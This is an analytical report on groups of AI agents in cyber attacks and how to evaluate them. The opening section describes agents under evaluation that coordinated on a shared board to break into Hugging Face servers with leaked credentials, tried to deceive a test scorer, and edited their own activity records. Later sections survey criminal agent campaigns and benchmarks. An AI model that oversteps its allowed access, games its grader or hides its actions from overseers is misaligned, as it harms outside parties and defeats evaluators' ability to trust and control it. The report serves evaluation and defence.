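The attack began on 9 July, when the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records and asked whether anyone had login credentials. On 10 July, another agent found and posted to the board some credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Agents spent the rest of that day trying to access private datasets, with little success.

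Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its method. A third, which had been running a different project, said the new lead was more important and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

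Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. By the afternoon, about 60% of all messages and files concerned the attack. Agents specialised in different parts of it, and several new coordinators assigned the work. According to OpenAI, the group gained administrator-level control in several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after an agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

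Few agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records from private datasets, and 25 as following a direct assignment or a division of labour. The researchers did not check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, a shared goal and a public announcement were enough to redirect most of the group.

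Because it moved so quickly, the group lost the advantage of a wide search. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents on the board were looking in one place. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. The main coordinator hoped Hugging Face's network might be connected to the programs OpenAI was using in the test, but the agents it sent to look found no connection. The attack produced no useful way to deceive the scorer, and the agents' interest declined.

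Some of the agents kept working after the group lost its leaders. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, and none of the attack's 11 most important coordinators was active after that morning. The remaining agents worked inside Hugging Face's systems until they lost access on 13 July, and a new coordinator emerged that day. The number of reconstructed actions fell by about half from 11 to 12 July, which could reflect the loss of coordinators, the loss of so many other agents, or the lack of useful results.

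### What coordination achieved

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Agents obtained information about the grading process, built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, and maintained tools that other agents could use. Some also altered parts of their own activity records.

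The case for coordination is strongest for the grading experiments. One agent had to submit its work and another had to be running afterwards to read the result, so a single agent could not have done them however large its budget. The agents may have reached the other milestones only because hundreds of them did so much work. The investigators relied on AI models to read most of the records, and they say they don't know how difficult some milestones were or how much coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them.

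By 13 July, the group had still not found a general way to deceive the scorer. It was trying to defeat a check on how agents had obtained their flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out on the first night.

Communication probably made this mistake worse. The founder told its successor about the supposed check when it handed over its notes, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task in case the scorer noticed. An agent that had never seen the board might have worked out the flag, submitted it and passed. Some agents on the board may have done so too, but the others would not have found out, because an agent's run ended when it submitted.

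OpenAI makes the operation sound more successful, writing that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That fairly describes the intrusion, in which agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. But most agents wanted the intrusion to get them past the scorer, and it did not. An attacker who wanted Hugging Face's data would have considered the same operation a success.

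It is also hard to tell how much of the intrusion depended on coordination. Individual agents made the crucial discoveries, and one agent both found the credentials and achieved the first breakthrough. A single agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential in May, during an unrelated training task, so at least that step did not require a group. With tens of thousands of agents running, a few would probably have made rare discoveries without communicating.

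The board clearly affected what happened next. The agent that found the credentials was responding to a request, and others used what it posted. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read protected data. Without the board, it would have had to obtain that access itself. But many agents repeated one another's work, and hundreds of agents using the same successful method don't necessarily achieve more. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts" while trying to organise them.

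Measuring the communication gain would require a second group of agents with the same tasks and token budgets but no board. OpenAI was not running an experiment on coordination, so there was no such group, and its published investigation leaves out the agents' token budgets. The tens of thousands of agents that never joined the board are a poor comparison group. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join, and those that joined mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. The larger budgets would make the agents on the board look more capable than the others, and the harder tasks would make them look less capable.

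## How have attackers used groups of agents?

Attackers have used groups of agents mainly to work on many targets at once. People chose the targets, and the agents did most of the work. In some campaigns, the agents also built on one another's findings, but the public evidence doesn't show how many break-ins depended on this. These agents ran in systems that people had set up for an attack, unlike the Hugging Face agents, which formed a group on their own.

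### About thirty organisations at once

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the operation.

Bricklayer's *Inside the first multi agent AI orchestrated cyberattack* describes how the attackers' framework broke a strategy into small steps and gave them to specialised subagents, while people acted as strategists. Bricklayer is a security vendor interpreting Anthropic's findings, so its account does not independently confirm them.

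Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the attack compromised multiple networks at once, despite failings in Claude's reasoning and methods. The figure of thirty covers every organisation attacked, whether or not it was breached. The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of how much control people kept, because choosing a target takes little work but shapes the rest of the attack.

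### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Google's investigators traced another campaign, in the second quarter of 2026, to an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure, then used an AI coding chatbot to build a multi-agent framework. The framework compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

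The agents solved technical problems without an operator, but they followed instructions that the attacker had prepared. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* compares the operation's speed and scale with those of larger, better-resourced groups. According to Google, the theft of thousands of credentials is confirmed, but a stolen login does not by itself show that the attacker broke into the organisation that issued it.

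### Twelve waves against Taiwan

In early July 2026, agents attacked government systems in Taiwan for about four days. Dream, an Israeli AI company, later recovered what it describes as the attackers' entire workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that subagents ran in 12 waves, with up to eight running at once, each with its own target or technique. Dream found that the agents had mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

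Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that attacks had come from overseas, but it described a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents (ChinaTechNews, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). The ministry also said the affected bodies had "handled" the incident (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). The detailed figures come from Dream. Tenable, another security company, notes in *The Agentic AI threat cluster* that only Dream has published a technical analysis of the archive.

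People disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, said it was believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Kevin Surace, chief executive of TokenCore, called it "near-autonomous", pointing out that people had picked the targets, set the objectives and built the framework, and had reportedly persuaded the model that it was doing an authorised security test.

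In their most striking initiative, the agents followed a link from a government portal to public documentation for a national login system, downloaded sample code and searched it for weaknesses. According to Tenable, none of their findings led to a confirmed exploit. The actual break-ins relied on flaws that standard security testing could have found.

It is also unclear how far the attack spread. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the attack moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Tenable writes that the operation expanded "to reach" them, which could mean anything from probing a website to entering a network. Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the nuclear agency among the targets. Dream's total of 85 covers government accounts, so it seems safer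 to call the energy companies targets than confirmed victims.

### More than a thousand online shops

The most detailed view of a criminal campaign comes from attackers who left their own systems unsecured. They used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates agents towards a goal and is controlled through web pages called panels. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a report for the security company NorForge, identified more than 20 unsecured panels as probably malicious. Fourteen of them, holding over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group that wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems.

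*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the campaign began on 25 September 2026 and tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. The agents breached about 100 companies, or one for every 12 attempts. They used about $5,000 worth of tokens, which works out at $50 per breach and about $4 per website. The $5,000 excludes the attackers' time and any other costs.

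News reports attribute the campaign to one person, but Snorre refers to a cluster of activity and a group. The 14 panels may therefore belong to one person or several.

Three of the companies have responded publicly, according to *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The machinery maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had accessed a site without sensitive data. The engine maker Cummins said it was still investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Reuters could not determine whether the breaches led to data theft, according to *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

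For most of the other companies, the evidence of a breach probably comes from the panels, which show whether the agents reached their goal. Agents can be wrong about that, so the figure of 100 is less certain than if the victims had confirmed it.

Other attackers have used the same program. Arghire (2026) reports at least three in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*. One of the attackers Snorre observed obtained credit card information.

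### Forty-four agents in Japan

In October 2026, an attacker used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool, mainly against organisations in Japan. TrendAI, a division of the security company Trend Micro, examined the attacker's server, which was open to the internet. CyberStrikeAI divided the work, from reconnaissance to a final report, among 44 agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

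TrendAI found that at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, had undergone "validation activity", apparently meaning that the tool checked whether suspected weaknesses were real. Confirming a weakness is not the same as breaking in, so these 19 cases count as attempts. TrendAI is the only source for these figures.

The number 44 may refer to roles rather than instances running at the same time. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* showed that one agent can play many roles in turn, so a long list of roles doesn't mean there were many agents.

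TrendAI also examined servers belonging to two less automated operations. In one, a person led the attack with help from a language model and stole land and commercial records, login credentials and email data. In the other, an experienced attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. The clearest theft among the three cases came from an attack led by a person, but the targets and the attackers' skills differed too much for a fair comparison.

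Attackers have also used ARTEX, an open multi-agent testing framework that its developers released in July (Marchive, 2026, *Test d’intrusion*). Their targets included organisations in South Korea and Japan. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions with such frameworks as highly automated. By mid-November, attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent frameworks, according to the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The wave of offensive agentic AI began in Asia in September and was still spreading on 1 December (Marchive, 2026, *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*).

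These reports are good evidence that multi-agent frameworks are becoming common, but weaker evidence that teamwork between agents helps attackers, because an attacker can download one and gain nothing from the extra agents.

### Did the agents share information?

Agents can share information while working on one target, or pass lessons from one target to the next. The table separates these two uses because attackers may need only one of them.

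| Campaign | Sharing within one target | Sharing between targets |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Subagents carried out parts of a plan that changed as the attack went on | Unclear |
| Credential theft, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Subagents reported back, and their findings guided later waves | Probably, across connected systems |
| Online shops, autumn 2026 | Agents wrote to and read from a shared board | Each project had a separate board |
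| Japan, October 2026 | The tool divided stages of the work among agents | Unclear |

The blog Exploring ChatGPT, summarising Dream's research on Taiwan, says each agent could investigate on its own, report back, and feed its findings into later waves. That resembles a central orchestrator with 12 rounds of work and at most 96 subagent runs. Agents in the same wave may have exchanged nothing until it ended. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan*, said the agents ranked possible routes and changed direction when a technique failed, which a single agent that kept good notes could also do.

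Cairn gives the clearest evidence that a system allowed agents to share discoveries. Its agents post each discovery to their project's board, where every agent on the project can read it, along with any hints a person adds. But if only one agent is working on a shop, the board serves only as that agent's notes.

The boards also kept the 1,100 projects separate, so an agent that found a weakness common to many shops could not use its board to tell the agents attacking other shops. The attacker could have written such lessons into new tasks. Snorre found signs that software was generating many of the tasks automatically, but it is unknown whether those tasks included lessons from earlier attacks.

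To show that sharing mattered, an investigator would have to trace a successful break-in back through the records. In the accounting-firm example, the records would show that Agent B found the login details and Agent C used them. Dream's archive and the Cairn panels may contain such sequences. These would show that C relied on B, but not whether one agent with the same budget would have found both the login details and the machine.

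### More targets, less skill and faster retries

Running agents in parallel lets one attacker attempt far more targets. This benefit differs from parallelism gain and communication gain, which both concern success at the same task. A criminal who wants access to any online shop can roughly double the number of break-ins by attacking twice as many similar shops, even if the agents never communicate. A spy who wants one ministry's records gains nothing from attacking a thousand shops, so sharing information about that ministry among agents could matter much more.

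Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that these frameworks also reduce the skill attackers need, because they link reconnaissance, testing and later steps automatically. But a single agent can have the same effect. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who did almost everything through one Claude agent and preferred to give it vague orders.

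Human skill still matters. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, studied a lone operator whose agents scanned for vulnerabilities autonomously. According to Tenable, the operator's confirmed results came from manual work and included data from three systems and control over 11 others.

Agents also recover from mistakes quickly and can work without rest, though neither of the examples here required a team. In an extortion campaign documented by the security company Sysdig, an agent identified why a step had failed and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds, Tenable reports. The founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, said in October that an attacker's model had been trying to get into the platform's systems non-stop for 48 hours, according to Forlini.

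Tenable compared the Taiwan campaign with the lone operator and the extortion campaign, and found that the attackers relied mostly on familiar techniques. The changes were in how fast the agents worked, how much they did at once and how independently they acted. Forlini reports that open models can also make such attacks cheaper, though they may be harder to set up.

TrendAI similarly compares the attackers' techniques to "looking for unlocked doors", and Hogue-Spears said the agents in Taiwan "invented nothing new". They got in through weak passwords and badly configured systems and did not need a zero-day.

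Some researchers were more impressed. Snorre told Reuters that the agents attacking online shops had found solutions that were "not straightforward". Trend Micro describes two campaigns against government bodies in which agents wrote many of their own tools during the attack, which made the tools harder to detect with software that looks for known ones. Both views can be right, since an agent may combine familiar techniques skilfully.

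Careless attackers are probably also overrepresented in the public record. Investigators learned about the Cairn and CyberStrikeAI campaigns because the attackers had left their servers open. Snorre found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels, but assumes that state-sponsored attackers know how to secure theirs. More careful groups may use agents in ways that nobody has yet described.

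### Better models or better teamwork?

Attackers adopted multi-agent frameworks while the underlying models were improving rapidly. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common mainly because the tools had improved so much over the past year or so. Ji pointed to better coding and use of other software, which would help a single agent as well as a team.

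Investigators often can't identify which model attackers used. Exploring ChatGPT reports that nobody has publicly established which model ran the Taiwan campaign, and The Hacker News reports the same about the attacks on Japan. Without that information, investigators cannot compare a team of agents with a single agent that uses the same model.

The published results of the campaign against online shops don't show how many of the 100 breaches were due to teamwork, because no attacker ran a comparison with one agent working alone on each website. If single agents with the same models and the same $5,000 would have breached 95 companies, teamwork would account for about five of the breaches. If they would have breached only 40, it would account for 60.

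If the panels record how many agents worked on each project, researchers might still be able to make a rough comparison by checking whether projects with more agents succeeded more often for the same spending. But an attacker may assign more agents to valuable targets, which may also have better defences, or add agents to a project because it is failing. Teams could then look worse than single agents even if they were better at the work.

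## What do current cyber evaluations measure, and what do they miss?

Most current tests measure whether one agent can exploit a piece of software or break into a simulated network that no person is defending. In these tests, the newest models have already done both without help. The tests are weaker evidence about teams of agents, because they rarely compare a team with a single agent, and a model that fails alone might succeed alongside others.

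### The main tests

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers every test in the table except Zero Energy, which belongs to AISI. One agent makes each attempt at these tests, as far as their designers describe them.

| Test | Task | Budget | Scoring | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
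| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser vulnerability into control of the program | Five attempts | Share of 16 abilities shown in any attempt | Built-in software protections only |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | A cap on tokens but not on time | Flag retrieved through the intended vulnerability | None described |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on real software or hardware | Not given | Goal reached or not | None described |
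| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a multi-stage operation | Not given | Average success, and scenarios solved at least once | Simulated monitoring tools and employees |
| Zero Energy | Take over part of a company network | GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens | Administrative control gained or not | Automated protection, no people |

ExploitBench comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the research group Epoch AI. It contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a website's code. Many earlier benchmarks only required a model to trigger a flaw. Anthropic points out that this doesn't show that an attacker could do harm with the flaw. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 abilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses, and a program checks each one.

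GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI thinks memorization may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different one from its training and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built another version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. The model scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI describes the newer version's results as rates of running arbitrary code, and if these rates are averaged over all attempts, they would be lower than a best-of-five score.

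In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program's source code and an input that triggers a known vulnerability. It has to run its own code on a separate target and retrieve a flag, and a second agent judges whether the first used the intended vulnerability. The agent gets no credit for partial progress. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%.

An updated version of the benchmark from the July 2026 Hugging Face incident has 869 challenges and stays offline throughout each run, partly to make escape harder. Single-agent scores depend on this isolation, because a flag retrieved with help from a message board doesn't show what the agent could do alone.

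### Irregular's scores

Irregular's FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities, so an agent often has to discover a zero-day. For CyScenarioBench, Irregular turns real incidents into attack trees, which diagram the possible routes and what each step requires, and builds new environments around them. The company keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training. A third suite, Atomic Challenges, tests individual skills.

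Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
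| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, and they don't match the results very well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so it would be risky to predict a model's score on one level from its score on the level below.

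Some successes also depended on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra exploited a new flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the layer that isolates website content from the rest of the computer. In normal use, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past that layer. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its usual protections in place.

### Zero Energy

New models could soon complete AISI's earlier ranges. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. The later version also completed a range that simulates an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. AISI acknowledges that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts.

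Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers planted no route through the network because they wanted to know whether a model could find one. The model started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

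GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong, but 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

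Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Software on each machine looked for signs of attack, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. AISI switched off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models skip part of the operation by reaching protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

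Zorz reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results. A team of either successful model could now show an advantage only by finishing sooner or spending less. GPT-5.6 Sol would be better for testing teamwork because it failed every run, so a team could raise its success rate.

### A test with up to 64 subagents

OpenAI has also run a cyber test in which one agent could direct others. Its experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit new vulnerabilities in a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened. The model ran in Codex with web access and could start up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

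The system produced a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. The system also turned limited access to the operating system into fuller control within 12 hours.

The results were impressive, and this was a test of a coordinated system if the lead agent used what its subagents found. OpenAI does not report how many subagents the lead agent started, what they sent back or how many tokens they used. Its account of the test also includes no single-agent result on the same targets.

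Anthropic's 45-agent search for vulnerabilities and OpenAI's four-agent run on SEC-Bench Pro also tested groups of agents, but neither compared a team with a single agent given the same total budget.

### How success depends on the token budget

Evaluators usually limit an agent's tokens, steps or time. Until recently, these limits rarely changed the result much, because agents got stuck long before reaching them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows that this is no longer true. AISI and Irregular each tested models from November 2025 and earlier with unusually large budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both condensed the agents' histories so more would fit in the context window.

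The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Over the range AISI tested, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times as many tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The pattern must eventually level off because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

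A low token limit can make a capable model look harmless. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so even a limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half of its successful runs.

A single attempt is fairly cheap even with a large token budget. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times. To choose a limit, Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for most agents to finish. It falls as a larger budget lets more of them succeed, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to agents that are hopelessly stuck.

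The finding may not apply to every kind of work. AISI notes that results from METR suggest some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way. AISI also couldn't measure how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolds that let them keep working.

### Can one large budget replace a team?

For a single target with no deadline, one agent with a large budget may do as well as a team. In AISI's example, one agent with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. If an evaluator splits that budget equally among five agents, the formula predicts that each succeeds about 17.5% of the time with its 10 million tokens.

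How often at least one of the five agents succeeds depends on how much their failures overlap. If they all succeed and fail on the same tasks, the rate is still 17.5%. If their results are independent and every task is equally hard, it is 62%. The single agent's 30% lies between the two, so knowing how success grows with tokens is not enough to predict whether one agent or five will succeed more often.

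Five separate agents with 10 million tokens each would probably fail on most of the tasks that needed more than 10 million, because each agent would run out before finishing. Agents that passed on their progress might succeed, as one agent with 50 million tokens did.

An attacker with many targets and little time needs a team of agents rather than one agent with a larger budget. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, one agent would need about 64 days to break into 100 similar networks one after another. A hundred agents could attempt them all at once for about the same number of tokens, and most would finish within a day or two. These agents would not need to communicate, so the success rate on one network would be a good guide to the number of break-ins, but not to how quickly they would happen.

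A deadline can matter even with one target. Suppose a company takes ten hours to close the weakness an intruder is using. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or more, and a larger token budget would not have made them faster. If a team of agents could halve the time, a typical run would take 7.7 hours and finish before the weakness was closed.

OpenAI's browser test suggests how large the difference could become. If all 64 subagents had worked for the whole 41 hours, they would have done about 2,600 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent at the same speed about 109 days. This is an upper limit, since the lead agent may have used far fewer subagents and some of their work may have been redundant.

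A team also has an advantage when several activities have to happen simultaneously and each needs continuous judgement, for example if defenders are responding in two offices at the same time. If only the timing matters, one agent can write a program that performs several actions at once. The grading experiments in the Hugging Face incident needed a second agent for a different reason, since each volunteer's run ended before its result arrived.

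### How a score can mislead

Testing only a single agent can make a target look safer than it is. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, working on its own, did not break into any fully hardened target, but OpenAI's system, which ran the same model with up to 64 subagents, broke into a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's result was therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model. The subagents may not explain the difference, because OpenAI's system also had web access, which Irregular's did not, and the targets may have differed in difficulty.

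Best-of-several scoring hides how often a model fails. Suppose one model takes full control in one of its five attempts at each ExploitBench vulnerability, while another succeeds in all five. Both score 100%, so an evaluator might wrongly consider them equally dangerous in an intrusion where one failed attempt alerts the system's owner.

ExploitBench also combines partial progress from different attempts. If one attempt shows abilities 1 to 8 and another shows 1 to 6 plus 9 and 10, the score for that vulnerability is 10 out of 16, even though neither attempt showed more than eight abilities. Nobody tested whether one agent could have built on the other's progress.

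An easy way to make best-of-several scores more informative is to report the total tokens used across all attempts. OpenAI does this over four attempts in SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at least once, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens, so its higher score didn't come from using more tokens.

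When a team of agents gets a larger total token budget than a single agent, evaluators can mistake the benefit of extra computation for the benefit of teamwork. AISI's single agents solved about an additional 8% of the tasks when their limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If five communicating agents with 10 million tokens each beat a single agent with 10 million by the same margin, the extra tokens alone might explain the gain.

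The choice of tasks can instead lead evaluators to underestimate the value of communication. ExploitBench gives an agent the source code, its change history, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Each agent has all the important information from the start, so teammates have little to tell one another. A team might therefore do no better than separate agents on this benchmark, even if communication helps in other cyber operations.

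CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can connect the many steps of a long operation, but if each step must wait for the one before, only one agent has useful work at any time. To test a team, a task needs separate branches whose findings have to be combined, like the login details and the locked machine in the accounting firm's network. Tasks that require agents to act at the same time are even rarer than tasks with such branches.

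Noisy methods carry no penalty when nobody is defending the target. In the earlier six-stage example, the patient single agent did better than the team that shared its progress, but only when an alarm could end the operation. An evaluator using an undefended range would rate the two equally good and would also miss any advantage a fast team might have against slow defenders.

Irregular's scores suggest that this gap is important. Most scores rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but success at evasion barely changed. Gains on undefended networks may therefore overstate a model's improvement at attacking defended ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders.

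Some tests include defences. CyScenarioBench has monitoring tools that respond to an attacker, and *PACEbench* includes scenarios in which a model has to get past protective systems. None of the seven models it tested got past them, but newer models are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Finally, few tests record how the agents' messages affected the result. The published result of OpenAI's browser test would be the same whether one subagent found every important vulnerability and the lead agent ignored the others' reports, or dozens of agents each supplied an essential piece. An evaluator could therefore wrongly conclude that attackers need 64 subagents when two would be enough, or that 64 are no better than one.

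Agents can also pass on information without sending a message. RAND saw one model use progress that another model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. If evaluators don't restore a range to its original state between runs, a supposedly independent agent may benefit from an earlier agent's work and get too high a score. The evaluator might then credit it with a break-in that the earlier agent had mostly completed.

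### The case for simple tests

Evaluators have good reasons to keep testing one agent at a time. As AISI explains, limits on steps, tokens and time keep tests affordable and make their results comparable. A single-agent test also involves fewer arbitrary choices. To test a team, evaluators have to decide how many agents to use, what each one does and which ones can communicate. Two laboratories that made these choices differently might get different results from the same model, and neither would know whether its result was due to the model or to the way the team was set up.

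Simple tests can also be enough to justify action. Zorz reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results. One model had taken over a hardened network in every run, at a typical cost of $168, and proof that a team of agents could do it faster would hardly have changed that advice.

Cost is a weaker objection when a good range already exists, because evaluators don't have to build it again. At the median price, 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in tokens. Spending that amount on each of three setups (one agent, independent parallel runs and a coordinated system) would cost about $6,000, plus staff time and extra machines.

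The argument for simple tests is weakest when a model fails them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy. On Sandbox Bench, an OpenAI test made up almost entirely of zero-days, it solved one of 22 challenges, while GPT-6 Astra solved ten. But in the attack on Hugging Face, one Sol agent used a credential that another agent had found, and a test of Sol working alone would not have measured what it could do with that credential.

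## What would a sound test of a coordinated system look like?

A sound test would compare one agent, independent parallel runs and a communicating team on the same targets, and repeat the comparison with equal tokens, cost and elapsed time. It would then remove parts of the team, introduce faults and add a defender. Published studies have tried most of these steps separately. The main obstacle is the number of runs needed, because distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one can take hundreds per arrangement.

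### Three arrangements and three budgets

Evaluators should make the single-agent baseline as good as they can. It needs the same tools and reference documents as the team, and it should be able to keep notes, restart with an empty context window and check its own work. A general-purpose coding agent is a useful second baseline, because one matched the specially designed systems in tests by Bouchari and colleagues.

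The model's settings also need to match between the team and the single agent. When Shao and colleagues doubled the maximum token length for GPT-4.1 from 4,096 to 8,192, their system solved 10 challenges instead of 20. A carefully tuned team could beat an untuned single agent for reasons unrelated to teamwork. Evaluators should put the same effort into tuning each arrangement, using practice targets that don't appear in the test.

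The following example uses invented figures. Each agent gets through 5 million tokens an hour.

- **One agent** uses 30 million tokens in six hours, for $60.
- **Three independent agents** use 30 million tokens between them in two hours, also for $60.
- **A team of three** uses 30 million tokens in three hours, because its members sometimes wait for one another. It costs $90, because they write more and providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

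If the team has only $60 or only two hours, it can use at most 20 million tokens. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Held equal | One agent | Independent agents | Team | Parallelism gain | Communication gain | Team minus one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens | 50% | 44% | 56% | −6 | +12 | +6 |
| $60 | 50% | 44% | 46% | −6 | +2 | −4 |
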